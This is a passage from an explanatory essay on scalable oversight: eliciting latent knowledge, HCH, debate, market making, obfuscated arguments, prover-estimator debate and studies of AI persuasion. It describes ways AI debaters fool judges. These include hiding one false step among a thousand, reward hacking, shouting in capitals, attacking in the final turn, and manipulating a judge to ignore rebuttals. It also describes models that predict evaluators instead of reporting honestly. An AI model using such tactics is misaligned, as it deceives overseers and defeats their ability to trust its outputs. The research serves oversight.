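Here ω is what the person has observed, s is a possible state of the world, and O(s) is what they would observe in that state. The person works out the probability of each state without reasoning errors and answers accordingly. If two states produce the same observations, the person gives the same answer in both, however long they think. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a camera shows a diamond on a pedestal whether or not the diamond is still there. A model that predicts the person's answer reports the diamond as present in both cases, while a model that reports its own knowledge gives a different answer when the diamond is gone.

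Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is always correct. As long as the evaluators are right, an honest model and one that predicts their verdicts can earn the same reward. Such training might still happen to produce an honest model.

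Researchers have proposed other ways to draw out what a model knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how good its evaluator is, then asks it to answer as though for an ideal one, but nobody has an ideal evaluator to check the result against. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that people can ask about the facts instead of about what a person would say, although this draws out only knowledge the system can put into words.

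In market making, developers deliberately train M to predict what Hugh would say, and rely on Adv to show him what he is missing. Adv would earn a reward for revealing the blackmail if Hugh would believe it, as would a debater who could win by revealing it. But if the only evidence were a faint pattern across ten thousand messages that no person could follow, Hugh would reasonably remain unsure. M's most accurate forecast would then be that he is unsure, and training would penalise M for answering that someone is blackmailing Alice, even if M had correctly detected the blackmail.

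## Whether hard questions break into pieces a person can judge

Hugh can't follow a pattern spread across ten thousand messages, but copies of him might find it if each of them read a few. HCH needs this kind of division to work for hard questions in general. Someone has to split each question into parts that a person can understand with only an hour and a short message, and the answers to the parts have to combine into an answer to the whole question. The factored cognition hypothesis is that this is possible. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe it as roughly the claim that a large HCH tree could compute the answer.

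In debate, the debaters can break the question into pieces so that Hugh doesn't have to. But the true answer still needs a supporting argument whose steps he can judge.

Plenty of ordinary work divides well. Workers on a car production line, for example, don't need to know how to build a whole car. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it and claims that a function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to one step of that function, then to a library the step relies on, and finally to which version of the library the company runs. A person can check the version quickly without understanding the rest of the program.

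Splitting questions up would also help with safety. Developers usually supervise only a model's outputs during training, so it can learn any way of producing them. *Factored Cognition*, a talk from the research non-profit Ought, proposes supervising the model's reasoning as well, which is easier if the reasoning consists of small steps.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case against the hypothesis in 2022. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets split problems up successfully, and he is more optimistic about mathematics than about problems that involve the real world. But he thinks such examples prove little, because a project as large as making AI systems safe contains many subproblems, and one that people can't split is enough to stop it. If there were 50 subproblems and each had an independent 98% chance of splitting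 well, the chance that all of them did would be about 36%.

A good idea may also depend on seeing several parts of a problem at once. Suppose the best plan for the town is a bridge whose approach road also serves as a flood wall. The Hugh who estimates traffic has no reason to think about floods, and the Hugh who studies floods may not know about the road. The Hugh at the top could ask whether any design would solve two of the town's problems, but he would first have to suspect that such a design exists.

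Groups achieve more than individuals, but Wentworth doesn't think this settles whether hard questions can be split up. A group of 100 can always match what one person does in a month, because one member can do all the work. HCH has to match that person without anyone doing a large share of the work. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible the more time each Hugh has. With a month per question, few questions would need splitting, but every training example would take a month of Hugh's time.

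Wentworth also expects the problems of human institutions to carry over to HCH. When a critic objected that he hadn't explained why they would, given how different HCH is, Wentworth answered that its units imitate people. He seems partly right. Copies of one man should be free of office politics, but they can still make mistakes from having too little context, as when two Hughs assume different numbers of lanes.

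### Human experiments

Ought set out to test the hypothesis with people. Stuhlmüller, who ran the organisation, described its early experiments as small and said the participants knew the research background. Success would therefore have shown little about people who didn't already know what amplification was for, and he planned longer experiments with paid contractors. LessWrong's *Ought*, an index of posts about the organisation, includes two later projects. In one, reported by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, people solved maths problems by relay. In the other, they evaluated arguments in pieces. A relay tests whether a person with little context can continue someone else's work. HCH also needs people to split a problem into parts that others can work on separately, which a relay doesn't test.

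Barnes and Christiano's debate experiments had more influence on later research. People debated physics problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, in front of judges who knew less physics than they did. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave them careful judges who couldn't work out the answers themselves.

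Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, so the researchers kept changing the rules. They added cross-examination, and they let the honest debater argue about whether the opponent's claims supported the answer instead of having to attack one of the claims. The second change dealt with arguments in which every claim is true but the overall impression is false.

They also had to change how they scored probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano switched to a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises misplaced confidence. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false, so exaggerating loses about 0.09 points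 on average.

One dishonest strategy still worked after all these changes, which was to build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, people could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied. Irving and others had raised the general problem years before, but the experiments showed that people could regularly cause it in ordinary language. The write-up gives examples but no win rates. When a commenter asked whether other experts could find the errors, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

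### One false step in a thousand

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks some related claim, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these statements is false. If A is true, the second statement is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Bob knows that F is false, but he can't tell which statement to attack unless he knows whether A is true.

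Alice can then split each statement again. To support a statement S, she picks another uncertain claim, B, and argues that B implies S, and that if B implies S, then S is true. Both claims are true if S is true, but if S is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 steps, and only one of them is false.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, Hugh has a 1% chance of finding it by checking ten steps at random. The other 99% of the time he finds ten true steps, as he would in a sound argument. If he began by thinking the argument was as likely to be sound as not, ten successful checks should raise his confidence only from 50% to about 50.3%.

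Bob can honestly say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and that he is sure one of them is. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. If Hugh rules for Alice in such cases, he rewards obfuscation, but if he rules for Bob, he rewards groundless doubt and no long argument can win.

Hugh can catch a bad argument much more easily when the conclusion doesn't depend on every step. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, ten random checks would expose a bad argument at least 65% of the time, and thirty would do so about 96% of the time.

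Cryptography provides a simple example. A quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime, even though nobody knows how to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to know which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, since a judge might see that Alice has chosen a much harder route than the quick test. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart because the honest ones were also long. Some honest arguments had about 30 statements when less than half complete, and Hugh would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to rule correctly on it.

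Bob could try to convince Hugh that Alice's whole approach is suspicious. An experienced physicist may sense, from having solved many problems, that her way of dividing this one will make things messy, but he may be unable to justify that step by step. Barnes and Christiano think experts are entitled to be 90% confident of far more claims than they could prove to a layperson with that confidence.

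Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be able to verify arguments too large for a person to understand alone, but only if those arguments are small compared with the computing power used in training. The results that put debate at PSPACE or higher assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano think people can trust only answers in a smaller class called MA, roughly those with a full proof short enough to write down and check. Doubly-efficient debate accepts this limit by having the debater write out the whole argument.

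### Amplification and market making

Amplification has no dishonest opponent, but obfuscated arguments can still arise in it. In a comment on *Debate update*, one of the researchers explained that this happens when someone splits a question into smaller ones that the model can't answer. Suppose Hugh wants to know whether a large number has any factors, and splits the possible factors into 1,000 ranges that are about equally likely to contain one. The model answers "almost certainly not" for each range. It is right about nearly all of them, but Hugh combines the answers and wrongly concludes that there are none. Nobody could tell this tree of questions from a good one without working through all of it.

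The error comes from approximating HCH rather than from HCH itself. A large enough tree of Hughs could try every possible factor and find one that works. Iterated amplification replaces most of that tree with a model, which can't do all of the tree's computation. Obfuscated arguments are therefore a reason to doubt that training can reach HCH's answers, but not to think those answers are bad.

In market making, no participant has to defend F, since Adv can earn a reward for exposing its own false step or for mentioning the quick test. But if Adv can't find the false step and Hugh remains convinced, M's best forecast is that he will believe F, and the market settles on the wrong answer. If Hugh learns to distrust all long arguments, he will also reject sound ones, and M will forecast those rejections. Plain market making limits this problem because Hugh has to read every step himself, and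 an argument short enough for him to read has fewer places where he could miss an error.

Letting Adv cite M's other answers removes that protection. M might correctly give each step a 99.9% chance of being true, and Hugh couldn't tell from those separate answers that one step had to be false. He would also have to ask about the steps as a group. The frozen copies of Adv might not help either, since a copy may be unable to identify which of its steps is false, though inspecting its internal workings might show that it didn't believe the conclusion. The experiments on market making can't settle this, because the trader wrote only one sentence at a time.

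### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the false step. Alice, the prover, splits up the question, while Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities. In outline:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few smaller claims.
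3. Bob gives probabilities for those claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If Bob's new probabilities disagree with his old one in the direction Alice named, she gains points. If they disagree in the other direction, she loses points.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the two of them repeat the process with it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice's score depends on how far Bob's probability was from that verdict and whether she named the right direction.

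She also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw made with Bob's first probability.

Suppose Alice uses her 1,024-step argument for F. Bob knows that F is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%. When Alice splits the argument into two statements, he gives each a probability of 50% and adds that exactly one of them is false. This agrees with his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing. They continue splitting until one step remains, and Bob gives that step a probability of 1,023 in 1,024.

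Hugh will almost certainly find that the step is true. In an ordinary debate, Alice would then win. In this version, she gains only 1/1,024 of a point if she said that Bob's probability was too low. In the one case in 1,024 where the step is false, she loses 1,023/1,024 of a point, so her average gain is zero. To do better, she would have to know which step was false.

Bob could abuse this power by casting a little doubt on every step of a sound argument. If he gives each of 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9% and insists that one of them must be false, Alice can show only that he is wrong by 0.1% about whichever step she picks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each of its supporting answers has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability

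ρ × ε

of changing. An argument that needs every one of 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000, so even a 0.1% doubt about each step could overturn it.

Evidence that overlaps is more stable. Suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if 50 of those 200 are wrong. If each of the 200 has a 25% chance of being wrong, the errors could in the worst case always come in groups of exactly 50, which would remove the majority every time. So 25% doubt about each study can produce 100% doubt about the conclusion, which gives ρ = 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect many conclusions in science and law to be about this stable.

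They prove two main results. Let d be the number of levels in the tree of claims. If Alice knows the answers to all the claims she uses and her argument is ρ-stable, then on nearly all questions her average payoff is at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹,

whatever Bob does. The second result covers a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who can keep her average payoff to at most

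(the chance that her answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can reduce by computing more. This limit holds even if Alice's argument is unstable or contains claims that neither side can answer. Developers could therefore look at Alice's average payoff after training to see whether she usually gives the right answer.

The extra computing power could still be large. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4,096 of a point, so η has to be smaller than that. Bob's work grows with 1/η², which is then more than 16 million, and with 8^q, where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. For three claims, 8^q is 512, and for ten it is about a billion. Splitting a 1,024-step proof in two at every level keeps ρ at 2, but the ten levels reduce Alice's guaranteed payoff to 1/2,048 of a point.

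When no stable argument exists, Alice loses even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe way to fail, since the judge doesn't accept a false answer. Buhl and colleagues point out that the method wouldn't be very useful if it failed like this on a large share of the questions people care about.

The proof also assumes that Bob can use everything Alice knows. Irving explained in a discussion of the paper that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or the material she is working from. If Alice were much stronger or a very different kind of model, she could choose arguments that she could follow and Bob couldn't. This is a serious restriction for anyone who wants to use an older, trusted model to check a newer one.

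The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. The corrected version, from July 2026, defines stability using the probability of each claim by itself instead of its probability given the others. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete working version, using reinforcement learning to train language models on long texts with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions and still report misaligned incentives, so the proof alone doesn't ensure that ordinary training will work.

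### Debates between language models

Most experiments on debate have used language models in place of people. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't, and debate made the judge more accurate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found a similar benefit that year when the debaters had information the judge lacked. On tasks such as maths and coding, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate gave weak judges little or no advantage over answering alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to report that training models to win debates made judges more accurate.

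Irving discussed a weakness of the Khan experiment in a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. The researchers gave the judge a tool that marked which quotations really came from the story. Honest debaters still tended to win when the researchers switched it off. Irving argued that this couldn't be optimal play, because nothing then stopped a dishonest debater from inventing quotations. The models may have been bad at lying, inclined to tell the truth, or prone to giving themselves away. The experiment therefore didn't test how well debate works against a capable liar.

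Newer experiments use stronger models and put them under more pressure to win. In 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on code, logic and maths in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. Claude Opus 4.6 debated before a weaker judge, Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro debated before Gemini 3 Flash. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model tries to persuade the judge, but only when the judge was capable enough. Consultancy is an easy baseline because nobody points out the consultant's mistakes, so a judge who does better with debate than with consultancy might still do just as well alone.

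*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* approximates training by having a model write several arguments and keeping the one that scores best. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, the judges were weaker open-weight models, and the tasks were programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Choosing the best of ten arguments raised accuracy by 20–40%. When the arguments began to exploit the judge's weaknesses, more rounds of debate reduced the problem. But improving both sides worked no better, within the margin of error, than improving the proposer against a fixed critic, so in these tasks at least, having a critic mattered more than improving it alongside the proposer.

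The clearest result from full training comes from Google DeepMind, where Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained models on competition maths with a language model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). When Alice wrote solutions with no opponent, the judge's scores kept rising, but her real accuracy soon peaked and then fell as she learned to fool the judge. When Bob criticised each solution, her accuracy rose higher and levelled off. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion alone and training on the correct answers. For example, if those two methods had peaked at 60% and 80% accuracy, debate would have reached about 69%.

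Bob learned to fool the judge too, by writing in capital letters and declaring that Alice's work contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of his criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some bad behaviour from Bob because developers discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. But they worry that a length limit could also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake. In another team's experiment, which used a small Llama model as the judge, critics learned to agree with a solution at first and then attack it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

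These results support debate as a way to make a training signal more accurate. They are much weaker evidence about obfuscated arguments, because the debates last only a few turns and the judge can read a competition problem's short solution in full. Irving thinks that experiments since 2020 have been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. He wants test questions that make obfuscation likely, and more debates between people.

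Irving argues for human experiments partly because of what Barnes's debaters discovered in 2020. He told The Cognitive Revolution that they worked out for themselves that they could win by steering towards topics where everything was confusing, a strategy the theory of debate did not cover. He regrets that little similar work followed for several years, including at DeepMind, where he failed to get it started.

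### How soon obfuscation matters

In 2023, a participant in an online discussion suggested that obfuscated arguments had made researchers lose interest in debate and amplification. Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, didn't understand why the result had changed so many people's minds. He saw no good reason to have expected these methods to work indefinitely, and he didn't expect obfuscation to be a big obstacle for a while in the task he cared about most, alignment research by roughly human-level models. He thought few experiments had been published because language models hadn't been good enough to do much more than write critiques.

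Christiano replied that he thought debate and amplification were unlikely to keep working as models improved unless someone made a major conceptual advance, and that obfuscated arguments were a big part of the reason. He was working on such an advance himself. But he saw little sign that the problem would matter in practice for models only modestly better than people.

They differed more over what to do in the meantime. Leike hoped to train AI systems to report every problem they knew of in another system's work. This would not be enough if a capable system could still get something harmful past a person with an equally capable assistant. Christiano was more worried about letting AI systems act and then judging the results, because a system might seize control of the measurements. He preferred to have people assess proposed actions before they were carried out. His approach therefore relies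 more on arguments people can follow, which makes it more vulnerable to obfuscation.

Results since 2023 have mostly matched Leike's short-term forecast. In the published training runs, debaters have won unfairly by shouting at the judge or by having the last word, rather than by hiding one false step among a thousand. But hiding a step would be difficult on the tasks used in those runs, so they are weak evidence that models would fail to hide one on harder tasks. Leike's forecast was also about roughly human-level systems, and by 2026 The Cognitive Revolution was reporting that models outperformed most experts on many security tasks.

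Christiano's longer-term doubt remains unresolved. Prover-estimator debate is the kind of new idea he asked for, but it covers only stable arguments between similar models. Irving, who helped design it, said in 2026 that the general problem was "still unsolved" and that AI developers had done hardly any work on it. He also expects that high confidence in a system will require examining its internal workings alongside debate or amplification, but said nobody yet knows quite how to combine the two.

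## Whether an idealised human's answer deserves trust

Even if training works and each scheme reaches its limit, the resulting answer can be wrong. HCH's answer is guaranteed only to be one that Hugh would repeat after consulting HCH. Market making's is one that no further argument would change, and debate's is one that no opponent can defeat.

Wei Dai, a researcher who has questioned Christiano's proposals for years, pressed this point in an online discussion in 2023. He had looked for positive arguments that HCH would be good and hadn't found many. He asked how future historians might explain why HCH was a good target even though human reasoning was apparently very unreliable.

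Dai thinks people reason badly even about subjects they have studied for years. One of his examples is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Most professional decision theorists apparently favour taking both boxes, which Dai considers a mistake, though many of them would say the mistake is his. Whichever side is right, many intelligent people have thought hard about the puzzle and reached the wrong answer, so more thinking by similar people might not help.

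In a later exchange with Irving, Dai added that people who accept a wrong philosophical idea are hard to talk out of it. He hopes that humanity can still make progress in philosophy if left alone, but doubts that the process could withstand much pressure from systems trained to change people's minds. Another participant replied that questions in ethics and decision theory mostly have no right answer, so people have to deliberate and decide what they want. On that view, Hugh can't be wrong about such questions in the way he can be wrong about clay, but his conclusion may still depend on which arguments he heard first.

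Christiano's intuition that a careful person removes errors faster than they appear may be the best way to complete Dai's sentence. It is a good reason to expect HCH to correct mistakes that Hugh would notice on a second look, but not mistakes he would make every time.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Extra judges help most when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose three judges each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of one another, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong if two or three of them err, which has a probability of

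3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. With eleven such judges, it would be about 0.03%.

Now suppose the judges are copies of one man who always gets the same 10% of questions wrong. The majority is then wrong 10% of the time, however many copies vote. The table also includes a case in between, where the judges all get the same 5% of questions wrong and make unrelated mistakes on the rest.

| Judges' mistakes | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of a very large number |
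|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 10% | 2.8% | Almost 0% |
| Partly shared | 10% | 5.8% | 5% |
| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Hugh and his copies would make mistakes of both kinds. If one of them misreads a borehole figure, another who checks it will probably notice. But if Hugh believes that clay near rivers is never deep, all 121 of them believe it, and a copy who checks the estimate will approve it for the same bad reason.

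Agreement among copies can also make Hugh too confident. Suppose he starts at 50% and three copies, each right 90% of the time, all tell him to build the bridge. If he treats their answers as independent, his confidence rises to 99.9%. If they always make the same mistakes, it should rise only to 90%. Replacing the copies with different people would reduce the effect of Hugh's personal beliefs, but not of biases that most people share.

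Random errors in human labels do less harm in training than systematic ones. Neural networks have learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any single wrong one. If people had labelled every 7 as a 1, a network would have learned to do the same. UK AISI expects random human errors to average out during training, so its safety case deals with systematic ones. AISI considers good human input one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. Researchers can compare people's verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers. It is also unclear how low the rate of systematic error has to be.

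Some past experiments may have made human judges look more reliable than they are. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed effective. They found that the evaluators probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Arguments that convince without being true

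Nobody in HCH gains by misleading Hugh, but it can happen by accident. One of his copies might read a consultant's report in the council's file, believe a clever but false argument in it, and pass the conclusion up as fact. Hugh's question may also contain an assumption that his copies can't check. If he asks what a bridge would save "given that the ferry will close next year", the copy who answers may have no way to find out whether the ferry will close. And if he asks for the best argument for the bridge, his copies may search through many and send him the one that most impressed them, whether or not it is sound.

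Market making and debate favour persuasive text by design, because both reward a model for its effect on Hugh. Both rely on someone having a reason to rebut a false argument, but a rebuttal may not be enough. Suppose Alice tells Hugh about a child who died because the ferry was late, and Bob proves that the ambulance would not have arrived any sooner by bridge. Hugh may accept Bob's proof and still feel that the town must build the bridge. Hubinger conceded that both schemes could settle on a wrong answer this way.

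An argument might also stop the judge from considering the rebuttal. A commenter on a post about debate pointed out that if one debater persuades the judge early not to look at the other's arguments, it can influence him without opposition. The organisers can require Hugh to read everything before he decides, but this won't help if the first argument has convinced him that everything after it is a lie. In market making, M's forecast would stop moving because no later argument could affect Hugh, and the system would treat that forecast as his settled view.

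The commenter thought extremely capable debaters might do stranger things, such as putting the judge into a temporary trance. He would have been more surprised if they presented anything like a real plan, and even then he imagined a flawed one, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine with a division by zero hidden in the proof. He thought very short messages would be safer, because they could hold a useful hint but not an elaborate manipulation. Joe Collman, who wrote the post, agreed that such outcomes seemed much less likely if the judge saw only about 1,000 characters from each debater at a time, but his own objection to debate didn't depend on manipulation.

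### Why a judge might reward the wrong answer on purpose

In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Collman argues that debate can fail even if the judge comes to believe only true statements. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues convincingly that rewarding his answer would be better for the world. The judge, Hugh, is supposed to choose the best answer to the question. But if he cares mainly about consequences, he may choose Bob's, because his verdict trains the debaters and he wants them to produce more information like Bob's.

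If answers can be at most k bits long, the debaters are in effect competing to find the k-bit answer that would do the most good if chosen. If they are capable enough to know a lot of valuable information, the winning answer will usually have nothing to do with the question.

One commenter objected that Hugh could use Bob's plan and still give the win to Alice. Collman replied with the example of people in a burning building who ask when to have lunch. One debater warns them about the fire, and the other suggests one o'clock. A sensible judge would reward the warning so that the debaters point out the next danger too.

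Another commenter argued that ignoring the question isn't a problem if it really is best to do so, and that a rational judge won't reward it otherwise. Collman replied that real judges aren't fully rational, and that if a well-behaved system sometimes ignores the question, doing so is no longer a clear warning sign. An observer would find it hard to tell whether a judge had made a wise exception or been manipulated by a debater. Asking only questions that seem safe would also no longer protect developers.

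Collman considers several remedies:

- Developers could discard any answer that a human judges, and show people only answers judged by a model. But the human's verdict would still train the debaters, so he could still reward Bob for that reason.
- They could choose a judge who always follows rules. But a debater might talk the judge out of this, and people may not want a system built on such inflexible values.
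- They could add a participant who argues for keeping to the rules. But if that argument were likely to persuade the judge, good debaters would already have anticipated it.
- They could allow only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. This seems to solve the problem in practice, but it also greatly limits what people can ask.

Judging each small step of a debate separately might also help, because the judge would usually see the conclusion that he should break the rules without seeing the argument for it.

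Collman was more than 99% confident that the problem arises with optimal debaters and a human judge who cares about consequences. He was only about 70% sure that it has no simple fix and that developers can't safely ignore it. Shimi's altruistic Hugh, who writes down a cancer cure when asked about the bridge, raises the same problem for HCH. Market making should be fairly safe from it when the answer is a probability of "yes", but not when M has to forecast any text Hugh might write.

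### Making a group harder to mislead than one person

Christiano addresses persuasive falsehoods in *Universality and security amplification*. He first sets aside rare, random failures. He writes that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of copies is very unlikely to contain two with that urge on the same day, so combining their work can make it more reliable. A clever argument for sabotage is different, because showing it to ten copies of the same person may turn all of them into saboteurs. Christiano calls such an input an "attack", and he calls the problem of making a group harder to attack than any of its members "security amplification".

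He hopes to solve this by ensuring that no copy ever sees a whole attack. Copies would split each question into simpler ones until the pieces were too simple to be dangerous. Let k₀ be the complexity of the simplest questions, which the copies can't split further, and let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If

k_A > k₀,

the group can split a dangerous question into pieces that are each too simple to be an attack. An attack on the group therefore has to be more complex than an attack on one person. Building groups out of groups would raise the limit again, until nobody could construct an attack complex enough to work.

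To measure complexity, Christiano imagines asking a person to pick a question at random. If μ(Q) is the probability that they pick Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

so the less likely they are to think of a question, the more complex it is. Half the time, they pick by thinking of some larger question and then choosing one of the smaller questions that would help to answer it.

Suppose every large question splits into 16 smaller ones. "How deep is the clay?" might help to answer questions about a bridge, a tunnel or a housing estate. Half the time, the person chooses a question by picking a large one and then moving at random to one of its 16 smaller ones. The probability of picking the clay question is therefore at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the large questions that lead to it. If more than 32 equally likely questions lead to it, it is more likely to be picked than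 any of them, and so counts as simpler. Christiano was sure that someone would find a better definition, but this one shows why splitting a question might make it simpler.

Developers would also have to check that simple questions are safe. Christiano estimated that ten people, each inventing a question every 30 seconds during a 40-hour week, could produce about two million a year. If they deliberately looked for attacks, he suspected they would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as by choosing questions at random. A year's work could then be equivalent to testing 20 million to two billion random questions, a range that includes the 100 million he felt fairly safe relying on.

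Even if every copy meant well, the group could cause harm. One copy might work out what the user wants, and another which behaviour would best achieve it. Each step seems innocent, but together they could produce a system that pursues a goal regardless of anyone's objections. Christiano thought the people involved would need to understand this danger, and that "just being sensible" wouldn't be enough.

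Christiano also worried about an argument that remains convincing however carefully Hugh reviews it. Hugh might be persuaded by a summary of how the argument convinced him, then by a summary of that review, and so on. Splitting the argument into smaller steps wouldn't protect him. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible false argument like this, and wasn't sure that accepting one that passed every such test should count as a mistake. Newcomb's problem may be an example. A philosopher who favours taking both boxes can probably defend each step of the reasoning, and so can one who favours taking only the closed box, but they can't both be right.

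Christiano later noted that his particular procedure for splitting up questions couldn't work by itself, though he still found the basic approach plausible. A commenter compared the approach to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved people and doubted that the bureaucracy would behave well.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a version of debate that assumes Hugh's judgement contains systematic errors and accepts only arguments that would survive them, instead of trying to make that judgement more secure. Irving assumes that Hugh is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

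Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. At the start, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all possible questions. Whenever the debate depends on Hugh's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace that answer with anything he likes. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would hold up whichever answers Bob changed.

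Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions, all equally likely, and ε is 1%, so Bob can change 100 answers. If Alice's case for the bridge depends on one borehole reading, he changes the answer about that reading and wins. If the answers to 250 separate questions all support the bridge, he can reverse 100 of them and there is still a majority of 150 to 100 in its favour.

Bob's rule would be too long to write down if it had to cover every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking him about each question separately. The organisers reset Cliff each time so that he can't adjust his choices, and they test him on a random sample to check that he doesn't mark too many questions. Cliff might have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving hasn't found a way to avoid this.

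It is also hard to decide what the 1% should be a percentage of. Hugh might be right about 99% of the questions people normally ask him, but trained debaters might ask him very different ones. If those make up less than 1% of normal questions, he could be wrong about all of them without breaking the assumption.

Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody has the right answers to compare with Hugh's. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, he would increase ε until the method stopped being useful for the task and then reduce it slightly. He admitted this wasn't an amazing solution. A value chosen this way could be lower than Hugh's real error rate, in which case the guarantee wouldn't apply.

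Dai also doubted that many useful arguments would survive. His example was about predicting whether computer programs ever stop, but the same problem arises with the bridge. Questions about the east bank are a tiny share of all questions, so if Bob can choose what to mark after he hears about the bridge, he can mark every question about the east bank, and Alice can't establish anything about the ground there.

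In their exchange about philosophy, Irving suggested that a system could at least detect when a question was beyond people's ability to judge. He compared this to Newtonian physics, which is wrong at very high speeds but reliable within limits that physicists can describe. A debate might not find the better theory, but it could show that a question lies outside those limits, and the system could then leave it unanswered. As with Christiano's cautious Hugh, this would make the system safer but less capable. Irving accepted that the approach would fail if people needed the better theory to survive, for instance in a contest between hostile AI systems.

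### How well AI systems persuade people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

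The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for the second experiment after coaching, in which they practised against the AI system and saw what it would have written in their place. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points.

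| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to various groups of humans. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

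Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

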